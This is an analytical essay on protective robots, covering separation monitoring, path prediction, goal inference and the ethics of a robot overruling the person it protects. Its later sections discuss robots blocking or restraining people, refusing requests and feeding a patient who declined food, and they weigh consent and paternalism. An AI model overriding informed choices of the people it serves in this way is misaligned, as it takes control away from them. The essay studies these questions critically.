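Some newer designs use more information about the person, but still not her goal. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that predicts how close the person and robot will get while the robot brakes. It assumes that her acceleration towards or away from the robot stays constant. This simplification is reasonable because the prediction covers only the time the robot needs to stop, and C allows for the remaining error.

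These methods work because the robot is the hazard and can make itself safe, often in under a second. They show that a robot seldom needs to predict harm early to avoid hurting someone itself, but not that it could predict harm early without knowing goals. Legged robots are a partial exception. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only set a limit from the worst case they measure.

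A simple kind of goal inference can still reduce unnecessary stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studied robots at two companies. Each robot stopped whenever someone entered a zone around it. A larger zone let the robot move faster, but more passers-by walked into it.

A camera recorded people's movements over several shifts, and software classified each person as using the robot's work area or just passing through. The software then replayed the recorded walks against zones of different sizes and recommended the one that would waste the least time. For one robot, it recommended reducing the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity across the two sites rose by 9% on average during the tests. If the software misclassified a worker as a passer-by, its recommendation would be worse, but nobody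 would be in more danger, because the camera never controlled the robot and a safety engineer reviewed every recommendation.

### Harm from something other than the robot

ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces that exclude the public and have only working adults near the robot. It doesn't cover healthcare, household products or service robots that the public can approach, so it wouldn't cover Shadow's intended work. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from a related standard, ISO 13855. Its current edition (ISO, 2024) covers people aged 14 and over and doesn't cover running, jumping or falling. If a child ran at the robot at 3 m/s, the distance in the example would have to increase from 1.90 m to 2.88 m.

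More importantly, separation monitoring protects people only from the robot. It doesn't protect a woman walking to a dangerous table, and it could even stop the robot from rescuing her. In the example, the required distance is still 0.65 m when the robot is stationary. The robot would therefore have to predict the accident sooner and be in position before she came that close.

An engineer can also fit a light curtain or laser scanner around a saw to switch it off before anyone reaches the blade, which requires neither a robot nor a guess about anyone's goal. ISO 13855 defines the separation distance as the distance that gives a machine's dangerous function time to stop before a person arrives. But some hazards take too long to stop. If a hotplate needs five minutes to cool, the sensor would have to detect a person walking at 1.6 m/s from 480 m away. A hole in the floor never stops being dangerous.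 To protect someone from a hole, the robot has to change her path or warn her, so it must predict where she will walk.

### Predicting a path without naming a goal

The simplest way to predict a path is to assume that the person will keep moving in the same direction. The wheeled robot of 2014 did this, and it rescued a proxy human without inferring a goal when only one was present. The NAO could probably have done the same, because its proxy human walked straight to a table, so the proxy's direction of movement showed where it was going as well as its gaze did.

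A model trained on recorded walks can make better predictions. In *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, Al-Tawil, Magnus Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a person's next velocities from recent ones. The network has no map or list of goals. It runs in real time on the onboard computer of a TIAGo, a mobile robot with a depth camera in its head.

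They tested the network on ETH/UCY, a standard set of pedestrian recordings from five scenes. As *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) explains, a model observes 3.2 seconds of each walk and predicts the next 4.8. The network's predictions were off by 0.29 m on average and by 0.51 m at the end of the path. Both errors were lower than those of the eight earlier methods in the comparison.

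Al-Tawil and colleagues write that the network made a single prediction for each walk, but one of their captions refers to the best of several, so it is not quite clear which the figures measure. Researchers commonly draw 20 predictions and score only the one closest to what happened. A robot can't do that because it doesn't yet know what will happen, so if the figures are for the best of several predictions, its errors would be larger than reported. The positions also came from existing annotations instead of the robot's own camera.

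At face value, a forecast with an error of half a metre is accurate enough to distinguish between tables 2 m apart. A robot moving at 1 m/s could also cross a good part of a room in 4.8 seconds. Such a forecast might well be enough to prevent harm to a person already walking towards a hole.

It is less useful when she is about to turn. The network usually predicted the initial direction of a turn correctly but made the curve too gentle. In the corridor example, the woman runs straight ahead until she turns into room 221, so a forecast based only on her velocity would probably show her running past the door. To predict the turn, the robot would need other evidence of her destination, such as the label on the package. The robot also can't tell from her path what she will do when she arrives.

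The average error is also a poor measure of how useful a forecast is. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with 80 people in the United States and France. Working in pairs, they built towers of blocks at small tables while a robot drove among them. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot:

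- The robot ignored people.
- It assumed that they would stand still.
- It assumed that they would keep the same velocity.
- It predicted their movements with a learned model.
- It planned its path and theirs together, on the assumption that people cooperate.

The robot didn't know which table anyone was going to. A lower average error didn't reliably mean it navigated better or made a better impression. The method that relied on cooperation did no better than the simpler ones, and people often failed to make way for the robot even when it made way for them.

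The experiment tested navigation, not accident prevention. But the problem with the average error is likely to be worse for a protective robot, because a half-metre error that is harmless on an open floor could be fatal beside a hole. A robot that blocks people's paths also depends on them giving way.

### Jung's objection to reading minds

A robot that watches someone's gaze can mistake an obstacle for a goal, but better data might correct that error. Jung objects more fundamentally to the idea that understanding people means working out their hidden mental states, and identifies three assumptions behind that idea.

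The first, which he calls the inside-out assumption, is that meaning travels from a person's mind to her behaviour, so an observer can understand what she does only by working back to the mental state that caused it. The mentalizing assumption is that the observer can do this only by inference, such as applying a theory or running a simulation, and not by interacting with her. The sufficiency assumption is that her behaviour and its context already contain the meaning, so a robot that failed to understand her would just need more data.

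The NAO's arena was designed so that all three were true. The proxy human's goal made it turn its head, the robot could infer that goal without communicating with the proxy, and the direction of the head and the positions of the two tables gave the robot all the information it needed.

Jung doesn't think most encounters between people are like this. He draws on conversation analysis and ethnomethodology, which studies the practical methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another. His example is someone in a hallway who raises a hand and moves it from side to side. Jung holds that this movement is only a potential greeting until the other person responds to it as one, so the two people produce its meaning together. On the usual account, the movement is a greeting because the person intended it as one.

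He therefore wants robots to use each action both to move the interaction forward and to propose an interpretation of the situation. The robot should then wait to see how the person responds and be ready to correct any misunderstanding.

Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics and says he doesn't mean to dismiss it, but he objects to making it the main foundation for social robots. His paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. He argues partly from large language models, which he says give sensible replies by predicting a plausible next step, without inferring mental states. This is weak support, because predicting a good reply might involve representing what the other person wants. Jung himself also says that robots using such models still interpret people as an uninvolved observer would.

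### Asking instead of guessing

Suppose a woman is walking towards table A, which is hot. A robot built on Jung's principles might say "That table is hot" and take half a step towards her path. If she stops and looks at the table, the robot can wait. If she says she is going to switch off the heater under it, the robot can step back. If she keeps walking while looking at her phone, the robot can move in front of her. The NAO that called out "danger!" and listened for an answer did a very simple version of this.

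The robot can learn from her response, but not from her path, whether she knows about the danger. The method could also work if she has no settled goal. If she is wandering around during a phone call, she may not be going anywhere in particular. Then the robot would be wrong to infer that her goal is either A or B, but it can still get her to walk somewhere else.

A defender of goal inference could answer that the robot is still inferring what she wants, just with better evidence. This disagreement may not matter much to an engineer, since on both accounts the robot should act and then observe her response. A more serious limitation is that Jung's argument concerns social meaning. A hot table will burn her regardless of how she and the robot interpret her walk, so the robot still has to predict where her body will be.

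Interaction also takes time. Suppose the robot needs one second to give a warning, and the woman needs one second to understand it and another to answer. At 1.6 m/s, she walks 4.8 m before the robot has heard her reply. A shout may stop her sooner, but in an emergency the robot can't wait for her answer before it moves. Jung's robot could correct a misunderstanding at its next turn, but an accident may happen before the robot gets another turn.

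The robot also has to get her attention and choose what to say. It can shout "Stop!" without guessing her goal. "Mind the ball" is more helpful, but only if she is going to walk near the ball. To choose between that and a warning about the table, the robot needs at least a rough idea of where she is going.

Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, also want robots to understand people through interaction, but they think robots still need to interpret people's intentions. They want robots to make their own intentions clear too, and they argue that if a robot can't interpret people, its attempts to communicate "would not reach the target". They warn that long spoken explanations can disrupt an interaction, especially in a group.

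Their paper is also a position paper, so neither side has shown how much inference a robot needs. But the guess behind an opening remark doesn't have to be very accurate if the robot has time to correct it. The NAO had a much harder task, because it had to infer someone's goal well enough to block their way.

### When acting on the inference does good

The consequences of a wrong prediction depend on how the robot acts on it. A factory robot that stops for a passer-by delays production by a few seconds, whereas a protective robot that blocks someone who was in no danger hinders the person it is meant to protect. Goal inference therefore has to be more accurate in a protective robot before acting on it is worthwhile.

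The benefit of inferring goals also depends on what else could have prevented the accident. Suppose 10 people a year would fall into a hole in a workshop floor. Covering the hole would be better than using a robot. If the hole stays open, a robot that assumes people will keep walking straight and shouts a warning would prevent seven falls, and a robot that infers their goals would prevent eight. Inferring goals would prevent only one more fall, and any extra interruptions it causes would count against it.

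The NAO and Shadow experiments don't show how much extra benefit comes from inferring goals, because they didn't include a robot that only predicted paths. Adding one would be simple. People in the test should sometimes turn towards the hazard at the last moment and sometimes walk straight past it, because the two methods should differ in those cases.

### Which method is enough

The simplest adequate method depends on what causes the harm and how much time the robot has:

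| Situation | Example | Method that could be enough | Does the robot need to infer a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot itself is the danger | A robot arm swings as a worker walks by | Separation monitoring | No |
| Another machine is the danger and can stop quickly | A saw | A sensor that switches off the machine | No |
| A lasting hazard lies on the person's present path | A hole straight ahead | A path forecast, then a warning or a block | No |
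| The person will turn towards the hazard later | The door of room 221 | Goal inference | Yes |
| The danger depends on what the person knows or intends, and there is time to talk | A hot machine that she may be about to switch off | A question or gesture | A rough guess may do |
| The danger depends on what the person knows or intends, and there is no time to talk | The same machine, with her hand almost on it | A shout | No, but it may be unnecessary |

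A robot can use several of these methods at once. Separation monitoring can run constantly to keep the robot from hurting anyone, while a path forecast identifies people who are about to walk into something. Goal inference is most useful when its prediction differs from the forecast. If a woman's forecast path goes past room 221 but her package is labeled 221, the robot can warn her about the door before she turns.

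## When a robot may overrule the person it protects

In the NAO experiments, a rescue succeeded when the robot blocked the proxy human's path, and in one experiment blocking the path meant disobeying an order. The proxy human had no view about being blocked or disobeyed. A real person may have a good reason to walk to the dangerous table, and then the robot would be wrong to stop her.

Harm is damage to someone's interests, such as an injury, a financial loss or a humiliation. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Consent is a person's agreement to something that would otherwise wrong her, and it is informed if she understands what she is agreeing to. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. In soft paternalism, one interferes only if she doesn't know what she is doing or isn't choosing freely, while in hard paternalism one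 also overrides informed, voluntary choices. Stopping someone from hurting someone else isn't paternalism, and it is usually easier to justify.

### Warning, obstructing and restraining

A robot that warns a person gives her information and leaves her free to carry on. A robot that obstructs her, for example by standing in a doorway, makes one option harder, but she may still be able to go around it. A robot that restrains her takes control of her body or of something she depends on to move. The robots in the experiments warned or obstructed people but never restrained them.

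The same movement can obstruct one person and restrain another. A robot in a narrow corridor is a nuisance to someone who can squeeze past it, but it may trap a wheelchair user. In his section of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls. If she is about to hit something or someone, the wheelchair locks her out and drives itself. This restrains her, because she is sitting in the wheelchair. The restraint is easy to defend when she is about to hit another person. But Poulsen always ranks safety above the user's choice, so she might also lose control when she wanted to nudge a door open with her footrest.

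A little evidence suggests that people prefer a robot to talk before acting. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot survey in which eight people judged how a delivery robot should behave when someone else needed the same lift. If the mail was urgent, they thought it most appropriate for the robot to explain this and ask whether the person was in a hurry, and least appropriate for it to do nothing. If the mail wasn't urgent, they wanted the robot to give way. The sample was very small, and the robot was running an errand, not protecting anyone.

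### Hard cases for the First Law

Asimov's First Law makes no exception for consent. If a woman knows that a machine is hot and decides to work beside it anyway, the law requires the robot to stop her, just as it would stop someone who hadn't noticed the heat.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, offer a way to distinguish overruling that violates a person's autonomy from overruling that doesn't. They treat an action as part of a conditional plan, C ⇒ A, meaning "if conditions C hold, do A". One person violates another's autonomy by acting on a plan that interferes with the other's plan. In their example, you plan to cross the street as soon as no cars are coming. Someone who pulls you back from an empty street interferes with your plan. But if a car is coming and you can't hear a warning, pulling you back doesn't interfere with your plan, because you never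 planned to cross in front of a car.

Similarly, a woman who believes the machine is cold probably plans to touch it only if it is cold, so a robot that blocks her respects her plan. If she knows it is hot and has accepted the risk, blocking her interferes with her plan. The test also covers advance consent. If she has told the robot to stop her whenever the surface is above 60 degrees, that exception is part of her plan. To apply the test, though, the robot must know what the person believes.

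A rescuer walking into danger causes a different problem. Suppose a girl is lying injured beside table A, which is dangerous, and her father is coming to carry her out. The NAO's formula adds up each person's score. If the robot blocks the father, he scores 1.00 and his daughter 0.08, for a total of 1.08. If it lets him through, both end up at the table in the simulation, for a total of 0.16. The robot therefore blocks him, and the girl remains beside the table.

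A better simulation would predict that he picks her up and both leave, which would score 2.00. But if he were more likely to be badly burned than to save her, a robot that minimises expected harm might stop him even with a perfect prediction, though many people would say he has the right to take that risk.

The intervention can also hurt someone. If 10 crossings in 1,000 were dangerous, Shadow's error rates would mean about 298 false alarms and at most 8 or 9 prevented falls. If one false alarm in 35 startled an unsteady person into falling, the robot would cause about as many falls as it prevented.

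Even a robot that prevented slightly more falls than it caused might be unacceptable. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) distinguish between harm that a robot causes by acting and harm that it allows, and they give more moral weight to avoiding the first. The people who fell because of false alarms would also have been in no danger until the robot intervened, so they would be harmed for the sake of protecting others. The First Law forbids both kinds of harm and doesn't rank them.

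When two people are in danger, Vanderelst and Winfield think it reasonable to save the one closest to danger first and then try to save the other. This works if there is time. Suppose Ann will reach a hazard in 10 seconds and Ben will reach another in 20. If the robot needs 8 seconds to reach Ann and 9 more to get from her to Ben, it can save both by starting with her. If it needs 12 seconds to reach Ann, it can't save her, and going to her first would mean reaching Ben after 21 seconds, which is also too late, so it should go straight to Ben.

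If a robot can save only one of two people, it could choose at random, which gives each the same chance, or it could favour a child or the person more likely to recover. Hutler and colleagues compare robots to search-and-rescue dogs. A trainer might teach a dog a simple rule, such as saving children before adults, but nobody expects it to weigh one person's chance of surviving the day against another's life expectancy. They doubt that robots understand what matters morally any better than dogs do. If they are right, people should choose the rule beforehand. The First Law doesn't provide one, because whichever person the robot leaves behind comes to harm.

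### A patient who refuses her medicine

Michael and Susan Anderson worked on a case in which the robot can only talk. In Scientific American, they describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take her medication. In the version that Vanderelst and Winfield discuss, the robot accepts the patient's refusal only if the medicine's expected benefit and the expected harm of missing it are both below a threshold.

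Suppose a nurse rates benefits and harms from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 4. A mild painkiller has a benefit of 2, and missing it does no harm, so the robot accepts the refusal. A heart drug has a benefit of 3, but missing it has an expected harm of 8, so the robot keeps reminding the patient. With a threshold of 9, it would accept both refusals.

The robot might also report the refusal to a nurse or another overseer. Hooker and Kim illustrate the Andersons' method with a medicine that would only make the patient slightly more comfortable. Each option gets a score for three duties:

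| Robot's choice | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Biomedical ethicists judge that the robot shouldn't notify anyone in this case, and the Andersons adopt that judgement. Their program learns a general principle from many such judgements and can then apply it to new cases.

A nurse can estimate that missing a dose carries a 1 in 50 chance of a hospital stay, but she can't determine from medical knowledge alone whether the patient may take that chance. Choosing the level of risk at which a robot may overrule a patient is therefore an ethical decision. The Andersons rely on ethicists and would keep machines from deciding cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions and that ethicists' intuitions seem no more reliable than other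 people's. They add that not choosing is also a choice. For example, a robot that stays silent because ethicists disagree still lets the patient miss her dose.

The psychologist Bertram Malle, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), thinks a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a child does. This is sensible for everyday manners, but the norms of a care home may partly reflect the staff's convenience. The patient could also set the threshold with her doctor. The reminders would then have her consent, at least until her health or her ability to decide changed.

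None of these people could turn the threshold into a right to refuse. The robot respects a refusal only when little is at stake, which is when a right to refuse matters least. A principle that the Andersons' system learned for health workers, quoted by Hooker and Kim, comes closer to such a right. Under this principle, a worker should challenge a patient's decision only if it "isn't fully autonomous" and the patient would also suffer harm or lose a major benefit. A fully autonomous refusal therefore stands, however serious the consequences. According to the Andersons' Philosophy Now article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, respecting autonomy requires, among other things, that the patient understands her condition well enough.

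Hooker and Kim also object to giving autonomy a score. They imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will benefit 10,000 shareholders by one point each. To rule this out, a scoring system must count the violation of her autonomy as −10,001 or lower. If there were only one shareholder, −2 would be enough, but it is hard to see why the manager's autonomy should be worth less in that case. The objection applies most clearly to systems that add up scores, and less clearly to the Andersons' learned principle, which isn't a simple sum.

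An engineer could instead use informed refusal as a filter. The robot would first discard every action that overrides the refusal, then rank the remaining actions by their outcomes. It could still give the patient information or, if she had agreed to it, notify a nurse. But the robot would need to know whether her refusal was informed, and she could die if it got that wrong.

The NAO robot has no such filter. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who agrees that the robot is ethical in a limited sense. She reasons that consequences matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory, so the robot can respond to one kind of moral consideration. She doesn't claim that it can choose the right action, all things considered.

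### Why "do no harm" is hard to specify

Hutler and colleagues start from nonmaleficence, the medical principle of "do no harm", which is less demanding than the First Law. It mainly forbids causing harm directly, while providing help is a separate duty called beneficence. They argue that health workers must not use a robot to escape their obligations, so any robot that takes over a task from them must at least do no harm. They identify four kinds of difficulty in programming a robot to follow even this principle.

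The conceptual difficulty is deciding which harms fall within a robot's "sphere of responsibility", meaning the harms it should have to prevent. A robot that can't climb stairs can't be expected to catch someone falling on the floor above, but if it can hear the fall, it may have to call an ambulance. Failing to act sometimes counts as causing harm, as when a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sphere may also include stopping a young child from swallowing a small object. Unlike the First Law, which makes no such exception, it may exclude harm that a competent adult chooses to risk, because people should be able to make their own decisions and take responsibility for them.

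The technical difficulty is listing and recognising harms. One member of the group is developing a "harm ontology", a network that links the properties of objects to the vulnerabilities of people, so that whether an object is dangerous depends on the person. A doorstep may be a hazard to a patient on crutches but not to her nurse, whereas the NAO's software marked a table as dangerous for everyone. The ontology is also meant to cover emotional harm, financial harm and harm to a person's dignity. A robot that used it and blocked someone in front of other people might have to count that person's humiliation as a harm.

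The moral difficulty is judging which harms matter in a particular task. A surgical robot has to accept the harm of an incision but avoid nicking an artery, and it must recognise when to hand a decision to a person. The political difficulty is that some trade-offs, such as giving up privacy so that robots can recognise faces, affect everyone, and Hutler and colleagues want democratic institutions to settle these.

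Their account leaves a gap for protective robots. They would let competent adults take risks but doubt that a robot should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous, so somebody else must tell the robot who is competent. A care home could record this in advance for each resident and each kind of risk, but a robot in a railway station would have no such records for the people walking past.

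### Should engineers build explicitly ethical robots?

Some critics would prefer robots not to make such judgements at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that the usual reasons for building machines that reason about moral questions without a person's input at the time are inadequate. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, but would allow research to continue.

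One reason given for building robots that can reason morally is that this would prevent them from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers already make dangerous machines safe by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. For example, lawn mowers have guards over their blades, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. They argue that if a robot is merely safe, its makers should call it safe rather than ethical, because ethics also concerns values, rights and what makes a good life.

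One argument for building moral robots is that they could refuse to let people misuse them. Critics reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. If an elderly man asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, refusing could protect his health but would override his choice. A car with a built-in breathalyser might refuse to start for a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner.

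In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield replies with the case of a child who is looking at her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Someone who stops her keeps her safe, but most people would also say he did something good. Winfield argues that the intention makes the act ethical. He accepts that robots have no intentions, but says a robot carries out the good intentions of its designers. This argument supports praising the designers more than it supports calling the robot moral.

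The comparison with the lawn mower is imperfect because the guard protects people from the mower itself, while a protective robot deals with hazards it didn't create and with people who may want to approach them. Dealing with these situations doesn't always require explicit ethical reasoning. Alejandro Rosas argues in the same collection that a robot with a limited job can follow rules that its programmers derived from ethical principles, as a cash machine does. He thinks robots will need to reason about morality themselves once they can learn about any subject and move around freely.

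Fabio Fossa describes a care robot that keeps feeding a patient of sound mind after she decides to stop eating. The robot is safe, in that it doesn't physically hurt her, but it overrides her decision. The Andersons add that acting ethically can require some harm. For example, a robot looking after a young boy might rightly push him over to keep him from running in front of a car. These cases show that "safe" and "moral" mean different things, but not that the robot must do the moral reasoning itself, since a programmer could write a rule to stop feeding a patient who refuses.

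Amanda Sharkey, who works on robot ethics, objects to calling machines ethical. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, she thinks researchers misuse the word and should aim to build safe machines. She also argues that robots lack moral agency and that humans must remain responsible. The replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins partly answer her too. The Andersons agree that their machines can't be held responsible, but they think a machine can still choose the right action and cite a principle for it. They don't want robots to have emotions, because emotions often lead people to act badly, but they think a robot must recognise the feelings of others. Fossa also worries about the vocabulary, because words like "agent" encourage false expectations, but he thinks the moral questions would remain whatever words we used.

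The two sides disagree less about practice. In 2019, Winfield considered the moratorium premature because the only explicitly ethical machines were a few laboratory prototypes. But he too was sceptical about using them in the real world, and he wanted public consultation and stricter regulation if they ever became practical. Other philosophers have rejected the moratorium and argued for a presumption in favour of selling such machines.

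Some researchers have recently adopted the vocabulary of safety. In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues presented their robot constitutions as a contribution to "semantic safety", although their test questions included ethical dilemmas. Winfield still spoke of ethical robots in his talk that year. *ARC*, the 2026 governance proposal, usefully divides the problem by site, but someone at each site still has to decide what the robot should do about the fourth glass of wine.

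### Who answers for a bad intervention

Vanderelst and Winfield hold that people are always responsible for what robots do, but that leaves open which people. The Andersons would blame a machine's designers and builders. Hutler and colleagues include the user. In their example, Atticus's driverless car runs over Betty's foot. They think he is morally responsible unless he could reasonably believe that the car would follow the moral principles that apply to him as a driver. It is no excuse that the car's principles differed from his own. When they wrote, US law hadn't settled whether the driver or the manufacturer would be liable.

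Suppose a care robot blocks a man with a walking frame, and he falls while trying to get around it. The ethical black box that Bremner and colleagues gave their robot would help an investigator, because it records how the robot reached each decision. Different records would lead to different people:

| What the investigator finds | Where the fault probably lies | Who may have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
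| The recorded positions don't match a separate video | The sensors | Whoever made or maintained them |
| The robot predicted that he would stop, as a healthy adult might | The model of the person | The developers who chose and tested it |
| The prediction was right, but the robot chose a worse action | The evaluation rule | The programmers |
| Someone had set the robot to block people at the slightest risk | The threshold | Whoever set or approved it |
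| He said that he knew about the danger, and the robot blocked him anyway | The treatment of consent | Whoever wrote or approved that rule |

The last two findings would require a recorder that stores more than the one Bremner and colleagues describe. It would have to store what people said to the robot, every change to the settings, and who made each change. The first finding requires evidence from outside the robot, because a recorder that gets its positions from faulty cameras will store the wrong positions.

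Even a complete record can only show how the robot came to block the man. To blame the care home for the threshold, an investigator also needs a standard for what the threshold should have been. A robot that records everything people say and do in a home also intrudes on them every day, so the residents should help decide what it keeps.

A record also comes too late for the person who fell. Winfield thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot "why did you just do that?" and get an answer in plain language. If the robot has explicit ethical rules, she should also be able to ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. If it would overrule her, she could then find out and object beforehand.
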